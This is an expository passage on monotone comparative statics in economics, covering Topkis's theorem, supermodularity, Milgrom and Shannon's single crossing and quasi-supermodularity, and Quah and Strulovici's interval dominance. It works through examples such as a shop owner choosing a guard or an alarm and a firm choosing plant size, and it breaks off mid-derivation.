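If t′ = t and the permitted set is a sublattice, the same steps show that the join and meet of any two best choices are also best choices, so M(t) is a sublattice. For the bakery owner, an oven alone and an assistant alone can both be best choices only if having both and having neither are also best choices.

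*Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2026) uses this property in a model where an agent chooses a set of tasks in return for a share t of the reward. The join of two sets of tasks is their union and the meet is their intersection. The agent's payoff is supermodular, so the union of all the best sets is itself the largest best set. If the share rises from t to t′, the gain from adding tasks rises by t′ − t times the extra reward they bring. The payoff therefore has increasing differences, and the largest best set never shrinks as the share rises.

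In the theorem, t can be a list of prices or anything else with a partial order. As Sarver points out, it doesn't matter how the parameters interact with each other, because the decision-maker doesn't choose them.

For two yes-or-no choices, supermodularity is also necessary if both choices are to fall together at all prices. Suppose an alarm is worth less to a shop owner who has a guard than to one who doesn't, and its price is between these two values. The owner then wants the alarm only without the guard, so a rise in the guard's price that makes the owner give up the guard also makes the owner buy the alarm.

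### Shifts and shapes

Decreasing differences restricts how the payoff changes with the parameter, while supermodularity restricts the payoff's shape at each parameter value. In *The comparative statics of persuasion*, Curello and Sinander (2026) explain that a condition of the first kind ensures that the decision-maker does not move strictly the wrong way, and that adding a condition of the second kind ensures a move in the right direction.

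In the proof, suppose a is strictly higher than b. Then a ∨ b = a and a ∧ b = b, so the supermodularity line has the same expression on both sides. Decreasing differences alone complete the chain, and a and b tie at both parameter values. So even without supermodularity, a rise in t cannot lead to a strictly higher choice, except through a tie. With one choice variable, this means the new choice is lower than or equal to the old one, because any two numbers are comparable. With several, the decision-maker can also move to a choice that isn't comparable with the old one, as the shop owner does in moving from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Supermodularity rules this out.

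According to Curello and Sinander, later theories also use one condition on how the parameter interacts with the choice and another on the objective's shape. Milgrom and Shannon, for example, replace decreasing differences with single crossing, and supermodularity with quasi-supermodularity, which depends only on how choices are ranked. Curello and Sinander add that, in their experience, such shape conditions often fail in economic applications unless any two choices are comparable.

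### Substitutes and the order-reversal trick

With two substitutes, we can often make the payoff supermodular by measuring one of them in the opposite direction. In the shop, let z = 1 − y, so that z = 1 means having no alarm. The payoff becomes 2 − 2z + 3xz at t = 0 and 2 − 2x − 2z + 3xz at t = 1. It is supermodular in x and z and still has decreasing differences in (x, z) and t, so the best choice of (x, z) falls from (1, 1) to (0, 0) as t rises. The owner gives up the guard and installs an alarm.

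*Lecture 6* applies the same trick to a firm whose capital and labour are substitutes, meaning that more of one lowers the marginal product of the other. If the price of capital rises, the firm uses less capital. This raises the marginal product of labour, so the firm hires more workers, which in turn lowers the marginal product of capital. If the wage rises, the firm uses less labour and more capital.

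Reversing the order on capital doesn't give the effect of a higher output price, because a higher price makes both inputs more attractive. It favours more labour but less reversed capital, so the payoff has neither increasing nor decreasing differences. Sarver's example has the same structure. The parameter t favours x over y by 3 to 1, and y falls as t rises. If t favoured both equally, with terms tx + ty, both would rise, since the solution would be x = y = t/6.

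*Lecture 6* notes that we can ignore a parameter by holding it fixed. We can't ignore a choice variable, but we can maximise over it first. For example, once a firm has found the lowest cost C(x) of producing each output x, it chooses x to maximise px − C(x). This has increasing differences in output and the price p, so a higher price never lowers output, whatever the technology. More generally, Quah, in *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems*, considers a parameter that enters the payoff only through a term involving one component of the choice. If that term has increasing differences, the best level of that component rises with the parameter, whatever the rest of the payoff and the permitted set are. The shop owner and the baker both drop the item that has become more expensive, and supermodularity is needed only to predict what happens to the other item.

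Reversing the order of some variables generally cannot turn three mutual substitutes into complements. Reversing one variable of a pair turns substitutes into complements, but reversing both leaves them substitutes, as *Finding Submodularity Hidden in Symmetric Difference* (2017) proves for yes-or-no variables. We would therefore have to reverse exactly one variable in every pair, but at least two of the three will always be either both reversed or both unreversed.

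A tourist can buy a ticket to a castle, a ticket to a museum, or a pass for both. Seeing one sight is worth 40 and seeing both is worth 70, so each of the three products is worth less to someone who already has one of the others. Suppose the price of the castle ticket rises from 20 to 40. If the museum ticket costs 20 and the pass 45, the tourist switches from buying both tickets, for a net payoff of 30, to buying the pass, for 25, and so stops buying the museum ticket. If the museum ticket costs 35 and the pass 70, the tourist switches from buying only the castle ticket to buying only the museum ticket. A higher castle price can therefore lower or raise demand for the museum ticket.

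If seeing both sights were worth 80, each ticket would be a substitute only for the pass, and no longer for the other ticket. Reversing the order on the pass would then make the payoff supermodular, and a higher price for the castle ticket could never increase demand for the museum ticket. In general, order reversal works when we can split the variables into two groups, with no substitutes within a group and no complements across groups.

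For more than two substitutes, it helps to look at the highest attainable payoff as a function of prices. Suppose a producer chooses outputs q to maximise revenue p·q minus a convex cost c(q), and let π(p) be the highest profit at prices p. If the best q is unique at each price, its entries are the derivatives of π. So raising one price never raises the supply of another output exactly when the cross derivatives of π are never positive, that is, when π is submodular. Galichon, Samuelson and Vernet (2022), in *Monotone Comparative Statics for Equilibrium Problems*, extend this equivalence to problems with several best choices.

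Galichon, Hsieh and Sylvestre (2026), in *Monotone Comparative Statics under Dual Submodularity*, find the matching condition on the cost itself. Suppose we have two production plans and move any part of what the first makes in excess of the second to the second plan. We must then be able to move some of the second plan's own excess back, so that the total cost of the two plans is no higher than at the start. They prove a version of Topkis's theorem in which these exchanges replace joins and meets.

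When the cost is quadratic, c(q) = ½ Σ hᵢⱼqᵢqⱼ, their condition is that the inverse of the matrix of hᵢⱼ has no positive off-diagonal entries. With two outputs this means h₁₂ ≥ 0, that is, making more of one output never lowers the marginal cost of the other. With three, outputs 1 and 2 must satisfy h₁₂h₃₃ ≥ h₁₃h₂₃, and likewise for the other pairs, so the direct competition between 1 and 2 must be at least as strong as their indirect link through 3. Suppose each hᵢᵢ is 1, h₁₂ = 0.5 and h₁₃ = h₂₃ = 0.8. Then h₁₂h₃₃ = 0.5 is less than h₁₃h₂₃ = 0.64, so a higher price for output 1 raises the supply of output 2, even though every pair competes. The producer makes more of 1 and so much less of 3 that making more of 2 becomes worthwhile.

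### When the permitted choices change

Topkis's theorem also covers changes in what the decision-maker is allowed to choose, but only if the permitted sets are ordered in the strong set order. Quah (2003), in *Comparative Statics with Concave and Supermodular Functions*, considers a firm that can use at most a certain amount of one input in the short run. If input bundle a satisfies a low cap and b satisfies a higher one, then a ∧ b satisfies the low cap and a ∨ b satisfies the higher one, so the permitted sets are ordered. If the production function is supermodular, relaxing the cap raises the use of every input.

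In the second case, a consumer's income rises, say from 2 to 3, and two goods cost 1 each. The consumer can afford (2, 0) at the lower income and (0, 3) at the higher one, but their join, (2, 3), costs 5. The budget sets are therefore not ordered in the strong set order, and supermodularity does not guarantee that the consumer buys more of each good when income rises. For example, the utility x + y² is supermodular because its cross derivative is zero, but a consumer with this utility spends everything on x at an income of 0.5 and everything on y at an income of 2.

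Quah's 2007 paper on constrained problems fixes this with a weaker order on sets and a stronger condition on the payoff. The strong set order requires the full join and meet, but Quah's C-flexible set order also allows points partway towards them. We can replace (2, 3) with (2, 1), which the richer consumer can afford, and (0, 0) with (0, 2), which the poorer one can afford.

Suppose (2, 0) is best at an income of 2 and (0, 3) is best at an income of 3. The poorer consumer could have bought (0, 2), so u(2, 0) ≥ u(0, 2). Now compare two additions of one unit of good 2, one to (2, 0) and the other to (0, 2). If utility is concave in good 2, the first unit of it is worth at least as much as the third. If utility is supermodular, having some of good 1 makes that first unit worth at least as much as it would be without good 1. Together,

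u(2, 1) − u(2, 0) ≥ u(0, 3) − u(0, 2).

Adding the two inequalities gives u(2, 1) ≥ u(0, 3). So (2, 1) is a best choice for the richer consumer, and it contains as much of good 1 as before.

Quah shows that demand for a good rises with income if utility is supermodular and concave in every direction that raises other goods and leaves this one fixed. In the example x + y², utility is linear in x, so demand for y rises with income, but utility is convex in y, so the result doesn't cover x. John Chipman had obtained a similar result in 1977 for smooth, strongly concave utility. The ordinal form of Quah's condition on the payoff is also necessary for best choices to rise between every two sets that his order ranks. Budget sets are only some of these, and Quah leaves open whether the condition is necessary for demand to rise with income when there are more than two goods.

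Sometimes it also helps to redefine the choice variables. Quah considers a saver who can buy a safe asset and a risky one at the same price. Both pay out in the future, so for a risk-averse saver they are substitutes. Quah instead lets the saver choose total saving and how many safe assets to exchange for risky ones. If utility is additive over time and the saver becomes less risk-averse as consumption rises, these two choices are complements near the optimum. Under some smoothness assumptions, higher income then raises both total saving and the amount in the risky asset, but it may raise or lower the amount in the safe one.

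Quah's method requires goods that come in any quantity. *Directional Monotone Comparative Statics* (Barthel and Sabarwal 2017) drops this requirement and also allows the payoff to depend on a parameter. Its order ranks sets in the direction of one component at a time. This order can compare budget sets when up to two goods come in whole units, provided the change in income is a whole multiple of their prices. With three such goods, it can fail. For example, if each good costs 1 and income rises from 1 to 2, the only affordable partial move between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) exchanges half a unit each of goods 2 and 3, which is impossible when they come only in whole units.

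Demand can also fall in this case. Suppose a first unit of good 1 is worth 3, and a first unit each of goods 2 and 3 is worth 5 as a pair but nothing separately. Further units are worth nothing. Utility is 3·min(x₁, 1) + 5·min(x₂, x₃, 1), which is both concave and supermodular. With one coin the consumer buys good 1. With two coins the consumer buys goods 2 and 3 instead, so demand for good 1 falls. If the consumer could buy half units, the best choice with two coins would be good 1 and half of each of the others, worth 5.5.

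### Costs of adjustment

Changing a choice often has a cost, which needn't be supermodular. *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the Le Chatelier principle* shows that the prediction usually still holds. Suppose b was best at t, the parameter rises to t′, and moving from b to a new choice a costs C(a − b). The only assumption about C is that cancelling all the upward changes in a move, or all the downward ones, never raises the cost. A fixed cost of making any change satisfies this, and so does a rule that a firm can only change its investment in large steps.

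Suppose a is a best choice at t′ after subtracting the cost. By the middle steps of Topkis's proof, f(a ∧ b, t′) ≥ f(a, t′). Moving from b to a ∧ b makes the same downward changes as moving from b to a, and no upward ones, so it costs no more. Therefore a ∧ b is also a best choice, and it is at or below b. The paper proves this under weaker conditions that use only the ranking of choices.

If C also never rises when any single change gets smaller, then for any best long-run choice (when adjustment is free) at or below the old choice, some best short-run choice lies between the two. This is the Le Chatelier principle. For example, suppose a firm can change its labour now but its capital only later. If the two are complements, a higher wage lowers labour now and capital later, and the fall in capital lowers labour further. If they are substitutes, the firm adds capital later, which lowers the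 marginal product of labour, so labour again falls further. *Lecture 6* reaches this conclusion for substitutes by reversing the order on one input.

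## The ordinal view: single crossing and quasi-supermodularity

A strictly increasing rescaling of payoffs can break Topkis's conditions without changing any best choice, so those conditions are stronger than necessary. Milgrom and Shannon looked for conditions that use only the ranking of choices. Economists call a property of payoffs "ordinal" if every strictly increasing rescaling preserves it. Increasing differences and supermodularity are "cardinal", meaning that a change of units, such as from dollars to cents, preserves them, but not every strictly increasing rescaling does.

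Suppose a seller has a unit cost of 1 and can charge 2 or 3. Sales and profits, in thousands, depend on the season:

| Season | Sales at 2 | Sales at 3 | Profit at 2 | Profit at 3 | Gain from charging 3 | Profit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 10 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Quiet | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

Let the quiet season be the higher value of t. As with the seller in the city and the village, profit does not have increasing differences, because the gain from charging the higher price falls from 2 to 1 as t rises, but the logarithm of profit does. The ratio of profit at the higher price to profit at the lower price rises from 1.2 to 1.5.

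The ratio is also easier to work with when costs change. At any unit cost c below 2, it equals (3 − c)/(2 − c) times the ratio of sales at price 3 to sales at price 2. The first factor is the same in both seasons, while the sales ratio is 0.6 in the busy season and 0.75 in the quiet one. So log profit has increasing differences at every such cost, and the seller never charges less in the quiet season. At a unit cost of 0, for example, the seller charges 2 in the busy season, earning 20 rather than 18, and 3 in the quiet season, earning 4.5 rather than 4.

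Logarithms work here because profit is a margin times a quantity. For other payoffs the right rescaling may be hard to find, but Milgrom and Shannon's conditions make it unnecessary.

### Two conditions on rankings

Milgrom and Shannon state their conditions for choices that rise with the parameter, and replacing t with −t gives the falling case. An objective f(x, t) has the single crossing property if, for every x′ > x and t′ > t,

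f(x′, t) ≥ f(x, t) implies f(x′, t′) ≥ f(x, t′), and

f(x′, t) > f(x, t) implies f(x′, t′) > f(x, t′).

Under single crossing, if a higher choice is at least as good as a lower one at some parameter value, it is at least as good at every higher value, and the same holds for strictly better. The name comes from the graph of the gain from x to x′ against t, which can cross zero only once, from below. A positive gain may shrink as t rises, as the seller's does, provided it stays positive. Increasing differences imply single crossing, because a gain that never falls cannot go from positive to negative.

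The definition needs both lines because of ties. If x′ is strictly better than x at t and they tie at t′, only the strict line fails. The best choices go from {x′} to {x, x′}, so a decision-maker may move down to x, which was not a best choice before. If instead they tie at t and x is strictly better at t′, only the weak line fails. The best choices go from {x, x′} to {x}, so someone who chose x′ has to move down. Kukushkin (2009), in *Another characterization of quasisupermodularity*, calls the strict line "meet" single crossing and the weak line "join" single crossing, because each gives the corresponding half of the strong set order.

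The matching condition on the shape of the payoff is quasi-supermodularity. A payoff f on a lattice is quasi-supermodular if, for any choices a and b,

f(a) ≥ f(a ∧ b) implies f(a ∨ b) ≥ f(b), and

f(a) > f(a ∧ b) implies f(a ∨ b) > f(b).

Under quasi-supermodularity, if raising some components of the choice is worthwhile when the others are low, it is still worthwhile when the others are higher. This is single crossing with the other components treated as the parameter. Every supermodular payoff is quasi-supermodular, and so is every payoff with a single choice variable.

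The shop owner's payoff from the guard and the alarm is not quasi-supermodular. At the old prices, a guard raises it from 0 to 3 without an alarm, but leaves it at 2 with an alarm. Suppose instead the landlord pays for both, and a guard alone is worth 3 to the owner, an alarm alone 2, and the two together 4. This payoff is not supermodular, since 4 + 0 is less than 3 + 2, but it is quasi-supermodular, because adding either item always raises it. Any payoff that strictly rises with every component is quasi-supermodular for the same reason.

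### The theorem and its proof

Amir and Rietzke restate Milgrom and Shannon's theorem for two payoffs f₀ and f₁ on the same lattice, which could be f(·, t) and f(·, t′) for some t′ > t. They say that f₁ "single-crossing dominates" f₀ if, whenever the higher of two comparable choices is (strictly) better under f₀, it is also (strictly) better under f₁. Write M(S, f) for the best choices from a set S, and suppose that all the problems in question have solutions. The theorem makes three claims:

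- If f₀ and f₁ are quasi-supermodular and f₁ single-crossing dominates f₀, then M(S₁, f₁) is above M(S₀, f₀) in the strong set order whenever S₁ is above S₀.
- For a single payoff f, M(S₁, f) is above M(S₀, f) whenever S₁ is above S₀ if and only if f is quasi-supermodular.
- If M(S, f₁) is above M(S, f₀) for every choice set S, then f₁ single-crossing dominates f₀.

The sufficiency proof replaces Topkis's chain of inequalities with a chain of implications. Take any b in M(S₀, f₀) and any a in M(S₁, f₁). Because S₁ is above S₀, the join a ∨ b is in S₁ and the meet a ∧ b is in S₀. Then

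f₀(b) ≥ f₀(a ∧ b), because b is best in S₀;

so f₀(a ∨ b) ≥ f₀(a), by quasi-supermodularity;

so f₁(a ∨ b) ≥ f₁(a), by single-crossing dominance.

Since a is best in S₁ under f₁, a ∨ b must be best there too. Now suppose a ∧ b were not best in S₀ under f₀. The first inequality would then be strict, and the strict parts of the two definitions would make the other inequalities strict as well. Then a ∨ b would beat a in S₁ under f₁, which is impossible because a is best there. So a ∧ b is best in S₀. This proof uses quasi-supermodularity only for f₀, and a similar proof uses it only for f₁ instead.

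Two-point choice sets are enough to show that single-crossing dominance is necessary for monotone choice. Let x′ > x and S = {x, x′}. If x′ is at least as good as x under f₀ but strictly worse under f₁, then M(S, f₀) contains x′ and M(S, f₁) is {x}. The join of x′ and x is x′, which is not in M(S, f₁). If instead x′ is strictly better under f₀ but no better under f₁, then M(S, f₀) is {x′} and M(S, f₁) contains x. The meet is x, which is not in M(S, f₀). So whenever single-crossing dominance fails, monotone choice fails on some pair. This argument does not show that the condition is necessary when, say, every choice set is an interval.

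A similar construction shows that quasi-supermodularity is necessary when the constraint can change. For any a and b, let S₀ = {a ∧ b, a} and S₁ = {b, a ∨ b}, so that S₁ is above S₀. If f(a) ≥ f(a ∧ b), then a is best in S₀. The join of a with either element of S₁ is a ∨ b, so a ∨ b must be best in S₁ and f(a ∨ b) ≥ f(b). If f(a) > f(a ∧ b), then a ∧ b is not best in S₀. This means b cannot be best in S₁, because then the meet a ∧ b would have to be best in S₀. Therefore f(a ∨ b) > f(b).

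In the shop example, let S₀ contain "nothing" and "guard only", and let S₁ contain "alarm only" and "both", which are the owner's options if an insurer insists on an alarm. At the old prices, the owner strictly prefers to hire a guard when choosing from S₀ but is indifferent about hiring one when choosing from S₁. Raising one component has removed the owner's reason to raise the other, which quasi-supermodularity rules out for every pair of components.

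The result about changing constraints does not apply when the menu is fixed, as it is in many problems. A player in a game, for example, usually has the same options whatever the other players do. Kukushkin, who reads Milgrom and Shannon's theorem as two independent statements, gives a version for this case. A ranking is quasi-supermodular if and only if every single-crossing change to it moves the best choices up on every sublattice. One of the changes used in the proof puts every choice at or above some b ahead of all the others and keeps the old ranking within each group. For the shop, a subsidy of 2 on alarms does this. The payoffs from nothing, guard, alarm and both go from 0, 3, 2 and 2 to 0, 3, 4 and 4. The best choice goes from "guard only" to "alarm, with or without a guard", so the owner may dismiss the guard because alarms have become cheaper. The result is about all single-crossing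 changes together, so the best choices can still move up under a particular change when the payoff is not quasi-supermodular.

### How far apart are the two views?

Economists argued over cardinal conditions before they used lattice methods. Since Edgeworth and Pareto, they had called two goods complements if more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, which for smooth utility is the same as supermodularity. Hicks, Allen, Samuelson and Stigler rejected this definition because rescaling utility can change the sign of the cross derivative at any given point without changing what the consumer buys.

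Chambers and Echenique (2009), in *Supermodularity and preferences*, show that when there are finitely many choices and a higher choice is never worse, a ranking can be represented by a supermodular payoff function if and only if it can be represented by a quasi-supermodular one. Milgrom and Shannon's quasi-supermodularity condition therefore covers no additional preferences here, even though it looks weaker.

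It follows that any preference for more of everything has a supermodular representation, even if the goods seem to be substitutes. *Infinite Supermodularity and Preferences* (Chateauneuf, Vergopoulos and Zhang) gives a way to construct one. We give each choice a weight of at least zero and let v(x) be the total weight of all choices at or below x in the lattice. We set the weights from the worst choice to the best. Everything strictly below x in the lattice also ranks below x, so those weights are already set when we reach x. We can then choose the weights of x and any choices that tie with it so that they all have the same value, higher than that of every lower-ranked choice. The function v is supermodular because v(a ∨ b) includes every weight in v(a) or v(b), and the weights in both add up to v(a ∧ b).

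For the owner whose landlord pays, the ranking from worst to best is nothing, alarm, guard, both. With weights of 0, 1, 2 and 1, the values become 0, 1, 2 and 4. The ranking is the same as under the original payoffs, but an alarm now adds 1 without a guard and 2 with one, instead of 2 and 1. Chateauneuf and colleagues show that v also satisfies "infinite supermodularity", which extends the supermodular inequality to joins of any number of choices, so even this much stronger condition places no further restriction on such rankings.

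The two views do come apart if the payoff can fall as a choice gets higher. Chambers and Echenique (2006), in *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable*, an earlier version of their article, discuss an example from Milgrom and Shannon with two levels of one variable and four of another:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

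This payoff is quasi-supermodular. Moving from row 1 to row 2 always raises the payoff. Any move to the right that raises the payoff in row 1 also raises it in row 2, and any that leaves it unchanged in row 1 does not lower it in row 2. But no strictly increasing rescaling g makes the payoff supermodular. In columns 1 and 2, supermodularity would require g(4) + g(1) ≥ g(3) + g(2). In columns 3 and 4, it would require g(3) + g(2) ≥ g(5) + g(1). Together these inequalities imply g(4) ≥ g(5), which is impossible because g is strictly increasing.

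The 2006 version also asks whether data on a shopper's purchases could ever refute supermodularity. If each purchase is the only best choice at its prices, the answer is no. Either no utility function explains the purchases, or a supermodular one does. Sidney Afriat had proved the same for concavity in 1967. Assuming both properties together is a real restriction, however. Suppose a shopper buys the bundle (1, 2) at prices 2 and 1.1, and later buys (2, 1) at prices 2.1 and 1. At the first prices the shopper could also have afforded (1.5, 1), and at the second prices (1.5, 2), so

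u(1.5, 1) < u(1, 2) and u(1.5, 2) < u(2, 1).

Concavity makes the half-unit of good 1 from 1 to 1.5 worth at least as much as the one from 1.5 to 2, when the shopper has two units of good 2. Supermodularity makes the second unit of good 2 worth at least as much with 2 units of good 1 as with 1.5. Adding these two inequalities gives

u(1.5, 2) − u(2, 1) ≥ u(1, 2) − u(1.5, 1).

The left side must be negative and the right side positive, so no utility function that is both concave and supermodular fits the two purchases, although a function with only one of these properties can.

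### When nobody has ordered the choices

Milgrom and Shannon's conditions, like Topkis's, require us to know which choices are higher. This is obvious for quantities, but it may not be for job offers, insurance contracts or political candidates. In *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments*, Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2024) order only the parameter, which they call the decision-maker's type. Their condition, single-crossing differences, is that for any two choices the sign of the payoff difference between them moves in only one direction as the type rises. It can move in either direction, whereas under Milgrom and Shannon's condition the sign of the higher choice's payoff minus the lower choice's can change only from negative to positive.

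Suppose a phone company offers three plans. Plan A costs 3 per call, plan B costs 4 plus 1 per call, and plan C costs 9 for any number of calls. A person's type is the number of calls they make. The difference in cost between any two plans is linear in the number of calls, so its sign changes at most once. People who make fewer than 2 calls choose A, those who make between 2 and 5 choose B, and those who make more than 5 choose C.

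So the types who choose a given plan form an interval. Kartik and colleagues show that, apart from some cases with ties, this holds for every menu exactly when single-crossing differences hold. If a low type and a high type both prefer one of two options and a type between them prefers the other, the types who choose the first option from that pair do not form an interval.

They then recover an order on the choices from the preferences. One choice is above another if its payoff minus the other's can only go from negative to positive as the type rises. This puts C above B and B above A. The order leaves two choices unranked only if one is strictly better for every type. For example, a plan D that costs 12 plus 1 per call is worse than B for everyone, so the order doesn't rank D against B, but nobody will choose D when B is available.

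If no two choices are equally good for every type, then single-crossing differences are necessary and sufficient for there to be an order under which best choices rise with the type on every menu. Any such order must agree with the recovered order wherever the recovered order ranks two choices. The necessity proof again uses menus with two options. If the low and high types choose one option and the middle type chooses the other, then choices either rise and then fall or fall and then rise, depending on which option we call higher.

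This result does not use quasi-supermodularity. Kartik, Lee and Rappoport give two reasons in the 2019 version, *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions*. First, they compare different types' choices from the same menu, not one type's choices from different menus. Second, the recovered order ranks all the options that types choose from any given menu, and every payoff on a totally ordered set is quasi-supermodular.

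However, the recovered order may not be useful. With only two types, the sign of any difference can change at most once, so the condition always holds. When the shop owner replaces the guard with an alarm, the recovered order puts "alarm only" above "guard only". The choice rises in that order, but this only restates what the owner did. To predict that purchases of guards and alarms both fall, we still need the usual order on quantities and a condition like quasi-supermodularity.

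Some results don't require the choices to be ordered. Suppose an odd number of voters, ranked by type, compare two candidates, and their preferences have single-crossing differences. If the middle voter weakly prefers the first candidate, a lower type and a higher type cannot both strictly prefer the second. So everyone on at least one side of the middle voter also weakly prefers the first, and together with the middle voter they form a majority. Majority rule therefore ranks all candidates as the middle voter does, so it cannot produce a cycle.

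*The preference lattice* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) treats single crossing as an order on preferences and studies the least preference that single-crossing dominates every preference in a group. Suppose the choices are 1, 2 and 3. Ann ranks them 2, 1, 3 from best to worst, and Bob ranks them 1, 3, 2. A preference that dominates both must put 2 above 1, because Ann does, and 3 above 2, because Bob does. It must therefore rank 3 above 1, although Ann and Bob both prefer 1 to 3.

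If any two choices are comparable, every set of preferences has exactly one such least upper bound, so the preferences themselves form a lattice. A group's preferences can then rise in the strong set order, and Curello and Sinander prove that when they do, the set of choices that everyone in the group considers best rises too. With two or more choice variables, a least upper bound may not exist. For two yes-or-no choices, they find a pair of preferences whose least upper bound would have to rank (0, 0) above (0, 1), (0, 1) above (1, 1), and (1, 1) above (0, 0), which is a cycle.

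### What the ordinal conditions lose

Adding a term to the payoff can destroy quasi-supermodularity, even if the term depends on only one variable. Suppose the landlord stops paying, and the owner, who values a guard at 3, an alarm at 2 and both at 4, now has to pay 1.5 for each. The net payoffs are 1.5 for a guard, 0.5 for an alarm and 1 for both, so the owner hires a guard. If the price of a guard rises to 3, the net payoffs become 0, 0.5 and −0.5, and the owner buys an alarm instead. The two items behave as substitutes because the net payoffs are not quasi-supermodular, although the values before prices are.

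The supermodular values 0, 2, 1 and 4 (for nothing, guard, alarm and both) rank the four options correctly when the options are free. But if each item is priced at 1.5, an owner with these values would buy both, and the real owner does not. When costs are subtracted from money payoffs, the sizes of the differences affect the choice, so we can rescale only the net payoff. A consumer with a fixed budget is different, because prices determine which bundles are affordable and do not enter the utility function.

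Chambers and Echenique make the same distinction with Gary Becker's 1973 model of marriage, in which a couple's surplus depends on both partners' heights. If the surplus is supermodular, matching the tall with the tall maximises total surplus. Suppose two short partners produce 0, two tall partners 4, and the two mixed couples 3 and 2. Mixed couples then produce 5 in total, while matching by height produces 4. This surplus rises strictly with each partner's height, so some rescaling of it is supermodular, but the rescaled numbers no longer add up to total surplus.

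Amir and Rietzke point out that sums of this kind are very common in economics. In one of their examples, a polluting firm's profit is quasi-supermodular in output and research spending, but may not be once the government taxes emissions from output. Economists who need a condition that such additions preserve have usually gone back to supermodularity. Quah and Strulovici (2012) note in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property* that the sum of two functions with the single crossing property need not have it either, which causes difficulties when a decision-maker averages payoffs over uncertain states.

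## Conditions fitted to the problem: interval dominance and two-regime comparisons

Milgrom and Shannon present their main condition as necessary and sufficient for the solutions of an optimisation problem to be monotone in its parameters. But the theorem doesn't imply that the best choice will move the wrong way if single crossing fails.

Quah and Strulovici's *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order* gives the example of a firm choosing the size of its plant. Suppose the product sells at a fixed price of 1, customers will buy up to s units, and each unit of capacity costs 0.2. In a small market, s is 10 and production costs 0.2 per unit. In a large market, s is 12 but production costs 0.6 per unit, perhaps because labour is scarce there. Each unit of capacity in use earns 0.6 in the small market and 0.2 in the large one, and each idle unit loses 0.2.

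| Plant size | Profit, small market | Profit, large market |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 12 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.8 |

The best plant size is 10 in the small market and 12 in the large one, so it rises with demand. But single crossing fails, because a plant of size 20 is better than one of size 6 in the small market and worse in the large one. If only sizes 6 and 20 were available, the firm would build the larger plant in the smaller market.

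Milgrom and Shannon's necessity proof uses menus with two options, so it shows only that single crossing is necessary for the best choices to rise on every menu, meaning every subset of the possible choices. A decision maker may never face a menu on which the best choices fail to rise. For a firm that can build a plant of any size, for example, single crossing is sufficient but not necessary. Kukushkin remarks that a single set of best choices can be monotone "by accident", and that necessity results require a wide enough class of menus.

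The necessity result for quasi-supermodularity concerns changes in the choice set, so it is of little use when that set is fixed. The standard theorem also assumes quasi-supermodularity at every parameter value and implies that choices rise from any value to any higher one, although an economist may want to compare only two, such as a slump and a boom.

Someone who can't predict which options a law or a supplier will remove needs monotonicity on every menu, and the example of the two plant sizes shows what can go wrong without it. But most applied problems have a known menu, often an interval, and weaker conditions are then enough.

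### Interval dominance

In the plant example, single crossing fails only for pairs of sizes on opposite sides of the best size for the small market. Quah and Strulovici's condition leaves such pairs out. Let f and g be two payoffs on a set X of numbers. Then g interval-dominates f if the following holds for every x″ > x′ such that x″ is a best choice under f among all the available choices from x′ to x″:

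g(x″) ≥ g(x′), and g(x″) > g(x′) if f(x″) > f(x′).

Single crossing requires this for every pair with f(x″) ≥ f(x′). Interval dominance does not require it for a pair if some choice in between is better than x″ under f. In the small market a plant of 10 is better than a plant of 20, so interval dominance places no condition on the comparison of 6 with 20.

A subset J of X is an interval of X if it contains every element of X that lies between two of its members. For example, {1, 2} is an interval of {1, 2, 3}, but {1, 3} is not, because it omits 2. Quah and Strulovici proved that if g interval-dominates f, then on every interval J of X the best choices under g are above those under f in the strong set order.

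To prove it, let x″ be best in J under f and x′ be best in J under g, and suppose x″ > x′, since otherwise there is nothing to show. Every choice between x′ and x″ is in J, so x″ is best among them under f. Interval dominance then gives g(x″) ≥ g(x′), so x″ is also best in J under g. If f(x″) were strictly greater than f(x′), interval dominance would make g(x″) strictly greater than g(x′), which is impossible because x′ is best under g. So f(x′) = f(x″), and x′ is also best in J under f.

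The converse holds if g has a maximum on the interval between any two choices. Suppose x″ is best from x′ to x″ under f, but interval dominance fails for this pair. Then either g(x″) < g(x′), or g(x″) = g(x′) while f(x″) > f(x′). In the first case, x″ is not best on this interval under g, so every best choice is below x″ and the best choices have not risen. In the second case, x′ and x″ tie under g. If both are best, x′ is a new best choice below x″, which the strong set order doesn't allow. If neither is best, every best choice is again below x″. Interval dominance is therefore necessary in the same way as single crossing, but with intervals as the menus.

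### When to stop a project

A project pays 3 after one period, loses 4 in the second and pays 5 in the third. Its owner can stop after any period at no cost. With a discount factor δ, a payment i periods away is worth δⁱ of its amount now, so a higher δ means a more patient owner.

| Stop after period | Value at δ = 0.7 | Value at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.54 |
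| 3 | 1.855 | 3.105 |

The impatient owner stops after period 1 and the patient owner after period 3. Single crossing fails for stopping at 0 against 2, because the gain from the later date is 0.14 at the lower discount factor and −0.54 at the higher one. Interval dominance does not apply to this pair, since stopping after period 1 is better than either for the impatient owner. The pair would matter if a contract allowed the owner to leave only at the start or after period 2, because the impatient owner would then stay through period 2 and the patient owner would leave at the start.

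The result holds for any sequence of payments. Let dᵢ be the discounted payment in period i at the lower factor δ. At a higher factor δ′ it becomes αᵢdᵢ, where αᵢ = (δ′/δ)ⁱ grows with i. Suppose that at δ, stopping at n is at least as good as stopping at any date from m onwards. Then the sum Tᵢ = dᵢ + … + dₙ is at least 0 for every i from m + 1 to n, because otherwise it would be better to stop just before period i. Rearranging the terms, the gain at δ′ from stopping at n rather than m is

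αₘ₊₁Tₘ₊₁ + (αₘ₊₂ − αₘ₊₁)Tₘ₊₂ + … + (αₙ − αₙ₋₁)Tₙ.

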